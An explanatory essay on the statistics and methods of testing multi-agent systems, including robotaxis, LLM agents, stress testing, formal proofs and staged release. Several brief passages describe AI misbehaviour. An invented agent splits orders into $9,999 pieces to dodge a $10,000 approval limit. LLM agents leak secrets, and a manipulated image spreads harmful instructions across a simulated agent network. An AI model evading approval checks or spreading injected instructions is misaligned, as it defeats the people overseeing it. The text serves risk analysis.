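A designer can also save work by sampling. Suppose each case either always fails or never does, and the designer tests 1,000 of the 40,040 cases at random without finding a failure. The designer can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the cases, or about 120, fail. The percentage would be practically the same for forty million cases, so sceptics who point to the number of untested combinations overstate their case.

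They have a better point about which cases the designer samples. One of those 120 bad cases might be the mix of vehicles that meets outside a stadium every Friday night. It counts as only one case in 40,040, although it may account for much of the traffic. The calculation also doesn't cover an eleventh type of agent that nobody put on the list.

Another shortcut is to test every pair of different types, which takes only six well-chosen teams of five. This works if no failure needs more than two agents. The charging robots don't meet that condition, since any two of them draw 8 kilowatts together and the circuit trips only when a third starts charging.

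Recent experiments with language-model agents are far too small to support strong claims about rare failures. The 2026 study by Shekkizhar and colleagues averaged only about five runs per scenario. If an agent never leaked a secret in five runs of one scenario, its true leak rate there could still be as high as 45%. This 95% confidence bound comes from the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because the 3/n rule is too rough for so few runs. Five runs without a leak are therefore weak evidence that "the agents never disclose confidential information", though a single leak would refute it.

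Heng's guard also had no failures in its five trials. It deserves much more confidence than the 3/n bound suggests for so few trials, because the main evidence for it is the program that counts the runs, which anyone can inspect.

### 275 million miles

Serious road accidents are so rare that self-driving cars would have to drive millions of miles, and possibly billions, to demonstrate their safety, according to *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016).

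American drivers at the time had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a separate trial that either ends in a death or doesn't. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than this, the required number of miles without any death is

n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million.

A fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to bound its death rate. By the same formula, bounding the injury rate takes only about 4 million miles, because reported injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths. Measuring the death rate to within 20% is much harder because it takes about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would take even longer to measure because they would have fewer deaths per mile.

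Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That is nearly the distance Kalra and Paddock require, but their figure assumes no deaths. The newspaper article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts in the comparison because the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the same confidence requires about 435 million miles. Clubic says Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

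The comparison isn't quite like for like. The human rate covers every kind of road and weather, while Waymo's own comparison leaves out freeways and comes from areas with almost no snow, as auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out. The cars also ran many versions of the software over those years.

The evidence is much better for ordinary crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. But nearly all of this evidence comes from cars already on public streets, so it can't have justified putting the first ones there.

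### When the miles aren't independent

The formula also assumes that events in one mile are independent of events in the next. This is reasonable for many crashes but wrong for failures with a shared cause, such as the San Francisco blackout.

Suppose 100 cars work for 1,000 evenings without jamming a street. If each car caused jams independently of the others, the company would have 100,000 trials and could claim a rate below 0.003%. But if jams happen when something goes wrong across the whole city, it has only 1,000 trials, one per evening, and can claim a rate below 0.3%, which still allows about one evening with jams a year.

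Adding cars speeds up the collection of evidence about crashes, but not about city-wide events such as blackouts. If such an event happens on average once in ten years, there is about a 29% chance that it never happens during the 12.5 years that Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars need to drive 275 million miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars covers the same distance in 15 months, and the chance of missing the event rises to about 88%.

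Adding cities helps if their problems are unrelated. Observing ten cities for 15 months gives the company 12.5 city-years of experience with power cuts. But a faulty software update could reach all ten cities on the same day, and for that kind of failure the company has only 15 months of experience with one fleet.

David Harkey, the president of the insurance institute, warned that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

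### Meeting strangers in the laboratory

If real partners aren't available, a designer can at least test the system with agents that took no part in its training. These *held-out partners* stand in for the unfamiliar partners it will encounter after deployment.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) introduced Melting Pot, the best-known collection of such tests. A designer trains agents in a simulated game, such as one where players share a resource that runs out if they take too much. The evaluation then mixes these agents with a background population they did not encounter in training. The trained agents are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. The first version had over 80 test scenarios and revealed weaknesses in standard training methods that didn't show in the agents' training scores.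 A 2022 version has over 50 games and 250 scenarios.

Akbir reports that learning agents find it very hard to cooperate in games like these, and rarely recover once they settle into exploiting each other. The car that Distelzweig and colleagues trained by self-play also did worse among drivers it hadn't trained with, although harder traffic explains part of the drop.

Results also vary with the kind of partner. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), described by Hammond and colleagues, groups of language-model agents played a cooperation game over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents cooperated around 80 to 90% of the time, GPT-4 groups started near 70% and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60%. These models are long out of date, but a designer who had tested a trading agent only with Claude agents would have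 had no warning that Gemini agents cooperated less.

The number of partners limits what these tests can show, however many runs each partner gets. Ten thousand games with five unfamiliar partners are good evidence only about those five. To claim that a system copes with 99% of the unfamiliar partners it will meet, a designer needs to test it with about 300 of them, picked at random from the real population. Nobody picks partners this way. The benchmark's makers train them instead, so their variety is limited to what the makers could imagine.

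For cars, the strangers are usually simulated road users. A program trained to imitate people can react more naturally than replayed recordings or a car-following formula, but it may still react unrealistically in the rare moments that cause accidents.

Suppose real drivers fail to notice another car once in 10,000 encounters, and simulated drivers once in 100,000. A researcher who compares them over 1,000 recorded encounters has about a 10% chance of seeing even one real lapse, and will probably conclude that the simulation is realistic. If those lapses cause most of the crashes, the simulated crash rate will be about ten times too low. A realism score mostly measures ordinary driving, because that is what most of the recordings show.

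### Looking for the failure on purpose

Using a computer to search for rare failures is more efficient than waiting for them to occur. *Adaptive stress testing*, which researchers developed for aircraft collision-avoidance software and later applied to cars, uses a second learning program to control the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements. This program receives a large reward if the system fails and loses some reward for each unlikely disturbance it uses. Each penalty is based on the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so adding the penalties is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and the program searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure.

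Suppose the cars at the narrow passage use the rule that the lower registration number goes first. A crash requires one car to misread the other's plate (probability 1 in 1,000) and a braking fault (1 in 10,000). Random simulation would produce this crash about once in ten million runs. A search could find it in a few thousand, because it can trigger both faults in the same run. The sequence scores ln(0.001) + ln(0.0001), or about −16.1. A crash that needed three separate one-in-1,000 faults would score −20.7. The search would therefore rank the first sequence higher, since it is a hundred times as likely.

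The probabilities are the weak point, because engineers can measure how often a brake fails, but nobody knows how often cars running a rival company's next software release will try to squeeze past. The search also grows with the number of agents, since it has to cover combinations of world states and every agent's behaviour. Akbir adds that a search that tries to make an agent do as badly as possible tends to produce thoroughly hostile partners. A car that fails only when four other drivers work together to make it fail may be perfectly good.

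The sceptic therefore credits testing with too much in one respect. A failure found in simulation refutes a specification only if the disturbances that caused it could really happen. If the search finds no failure, the designer can't apply the 3/n rule, because the runs weren't a random sample.

### A robot with a proof

A formal proof covers every case, including the ones nobody would think to test. Proofs can also be combined in a way that test results cannot. If a designer proves that the first step of a two-step job always succeeds, and that the second succeeds whenever the first has, then the whole job always succeeds. If the designer has only tested each step, the first may lead to a situation in which nobody tested the second. The contracts between agents rely on combining proofs in this way.

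Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, nevertheless argues that verification alone is too narrow, and uses a simple cleaning robot to show why. The robot moves around a grid, senses rubbish, picks up as much as it can carry and takes it to a bin. The proof that it finishes uses a number for the work remaining:

- Each location counts for the amount of rubbish the robot believes is there.
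- A location it hasn't sensed yet counts for one more than the largest amount possible.
- Rubbish in the robot's hands counts for half.

Sensing, picking up and dropping each reduce this number, and the robot never moves twice in a row. So the number eventually reaches zero, and the grid is clean.

The proof looks sound, but it relies on the unstated assumptions that there is at least one bin and that the robot's picture of the grid is correct. If the robot believes there is rubbish in a place that is clean, it goes there and keeps trying forever to pick up rubbish that isn't there.

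Another robot can easily cause this. Suppose the first robot finds a pile too large to carry in one go and takes part of it to the bin. Meanwhile, an identical robot removes the rest. The first robot returns, still believing that the rubbish is there, and never stops trying to pick it up. Each robot has a proof that it will finish when it works alone, and the proof fails because they work together. (Winikoff mentions other robots as one source of such errors, but proves and tests only a single robot.)

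Ordinary testing found the problem quickly. Winikoff ran the program from all 35.84 million starting positions on a grid of four squares, which took about 44 minutes. Four kinds of error appeared, not counting the missing bin. A hundred random tests found two of them, and a thousand found all four. Winikoff therefore recommends combining the methods in small steps. The designer would compare random tests with an exhaustive check of a small version, then compare the program with the abstract model behind the proof, changing only one thing each time. If two methods disagree, the designer then knows the cause.

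Winikoff also cites a study of roughly 1,100 computer-related deaths up to 1992. Over 90% involved faulty interaction between people and computers, about 4% physical faults, and only 3% software errors. Proving that a program matches its specification would have prevented few of these deaths. The data is old, and 28 of the 30 software deaths came from a single Patriot missile battery failure in 1991, so the 3% could easily have been 1% or 10%. But a proof about a robotaxi's code would likewise not have covered the overworked staff who answered its requests.

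Deciding what to prove is also difficult, because "the grid will eventually be clean" sets no deadline and may be impossible if something blocks the path. The owner wants something closer to "the robot succeeds reasonably soon whenever success is possible", which is much harder to write as a formula.

### Six failures inside one organisation

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a practical guide for organisations that control all their own agents. It describes six failure modes to look for and illustrates each with an invented example.

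| Failure mode | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | A forecasting agent reads 10.5K units as 105K, and other agents order materials and book lorries to match |
| Communication failure | A grid agent calls a fragile substation "stable", and a publicity agent announces that power is back |
| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud detectors built on one model all miss the same trick |
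| Conformity bias | Planning agents fall in behind a colleague who favours social media |
| Deficient theory of mind | One agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises prices and kills the demand |
| Mixed motives | A stock agent splits its orders into $9,999 pieces to avoid a colleague's $10,000 approval limit |

Monoculture is the easiest risk to underestimate. If five detectors each miss 10% of frauds independently, all five will miss the same fraud only about once in 100,000. If they share a blind spot, they could all miss up to 10% of frauds. Testing each detector alone can't distinguish these cases, because the individual miss rate is 10% in both.

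Much of the guide is about *validity*, or whether a test measures what it's supposed to. For example, counting messages in which agents agree is a poor measure of coordination, because agents with conformity bias agree all the time. Reid and colleagues also warn that an agent with a reworded prompt or a new tool is effectively a different agent, so the old results may not apply. They suggest rewording prompts without changing their meaning to see whether the group's behaviour changes.

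Because simulations leave things out, one recommendation is to multiply the failure rate seen in simulation by a safety factor. A rate of 2% with a factor of 5 becomes 10%. But if no simulated runs fail, the result is zero whatever the factor. It would be better to multiply the upper confidence bound on the failure rate. After 300 runs without a failure, the 95% bound is about 1%, and a factor of 5 makes it 5%. However, nobody knows how to choose the factor, and no factor makes up for a failure that the simulation can't produce.

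Hammond and colleagues make recommendations for the wider case where agents have different owners. They want researchers to measure how well models cooperate, look for dangerous abilities that appear only in groups, and run open-ended simulations in which agents adapt to each other. They also want studies of how well such tests match real deployments. This recommendation matters most here, because without those studies nobody can base a safety factor on evidence. Full simulations of large populations would be expensive, so they suggest training smaller models to stand in for the advanced ones.

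One of their experiments shows what testing a single step can miss. They had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and checked each version against factual questions about the original. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The average loss was about 6% per step, which an editor who tested only one rewrite might accept.

The report also points out that competing developers may need to test their agents together before release, because the agents will meet afterwards. Companies may be reluctant to share unreleased products with rivals, so the report suggests that governments could help arrange this. Testing together would directly address the complaint that laboratory tests leave out an agent's real partners, at least for partners that already exist.

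### Releasing in stages

Both reports recommend gradual deployment, which includes real partners in the test while the possible harm is still small. Reid and colleagues describe four stages.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulations | Deadlocks, misunderstandings and errors that spread | Anything the simulation leaves out |
| Realistic but isolated testing | Trouble with real tools, data and time limits | Reactions of people and other companies' agents |
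| Small pilot with extra supervision | Conflicts with real customers and real traffic | Effects of size, and problems that the supervisors quietly solve |
| Full deployment with monitoring | Everything that happens, if somebody records it | Rare events that haven't happened yet |

If results at one stage don't match those from the stage before, the team should find out why before going further. It should look especially closely at how a pilot is supervised. If ten employees watch ten cars, a stuck car gets help at once, so the pilot doesn't show what would happen in a fleet where each employee watches 25.

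Performance can worsen abruptly as a system grows. In the earlier blackout example, 300 of 500 cars ended up stopped because the fleet could send up to 50 requests a minute and the staff could answer only 20. A pilot with 100 cars would have sent at most ten requests a minute and passed easily, as would one with 150 cars. Someone who didn't know the staff's capacity could not have predicted the failure from the trend in the smaller fleets' delays.

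But the company could have found the limit without adding any cars, by sending the staff 50 practice requests a minute. Many effects of scale occur because a shared resource runs out, such as staff, road space or electricity. A designer who can identify the resource can test its limit before release.

Other effects of scale show up in small groups. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one manipulated image caused harmful instructions to spread through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the population. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, it would take 20 steps to reach a million and four to reach 16. A pilot with 16 agents would have revealed that kind of failure within minutes.

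Staged release is less effective against changes in other people's behaviour, because those take time. Suppose one driver in 20 pushes in front of a robotaxi during a three-month pilot. After release, the share might rise to half as drivers learn that the cars always give way, so the pilot's measurement, though correct at the time, would be out of date. Agents can react to one another in a similar way. In simulated fishing, grazing and pollution problems that Hammond and colleagues cite, the best of 15 language models prevented the shared resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. In related experiments, when one agent began to take too much, others often responded by taking more themselves.

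How serious the risk of exploitation is depends on what the other agents stand to gain. Robots in a closed depot have no reason to exploit one another unless their rewards give them one. Drivers in a hurry do have a reason to exploit the system, so each stage on a public road has to last long enough for them to learn how.

A staged release is a test only if the company is willing to stop the expansion and states beforehand which result would make it stop, over what period results will be measured, and who will measure them.

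The wording of such a *stopping rule* matters a great deal. If a fleet blocks a street in half of all weeks and the company expands after the first clean week, the company has a 94% chance of expanding within a month. A stricter rule might require 300 clean evenings in a row. A fleet that blocks a street on 1% of evenings would pass only about one time in twenty. But the stricter rule takes ten months at each size, so growing from 50 cars to 1,600 by doubling would take about four years.

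Few companies would accept that. Kalra and Paddock mention that carmakers sometimes use a confidence level of 50% for components, which would require only 69 clean evenings. But the same fleet would then pass half the time. The choice between these rules depends on how bad a blocked street is, which is a question about the goal rather than statistics. The company can also shorten the wait by adding drills to the rule, such as a simulated power cut at every new fleet size.

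A stopping rule should also cover the period after the last stage, since the rare events are still to come. Stock exchanges automatically halt trading when prices move too sharply, and a fleet could similarly stop taking passengers and leave the traffic lanes once a set number of its cars are stuck. This limits the harm from unpredicted failures. The automatic halt has to be tested in the conditions that would trigger it, because a car that needs a phone signal to receive the order won't pull over when the network is down.
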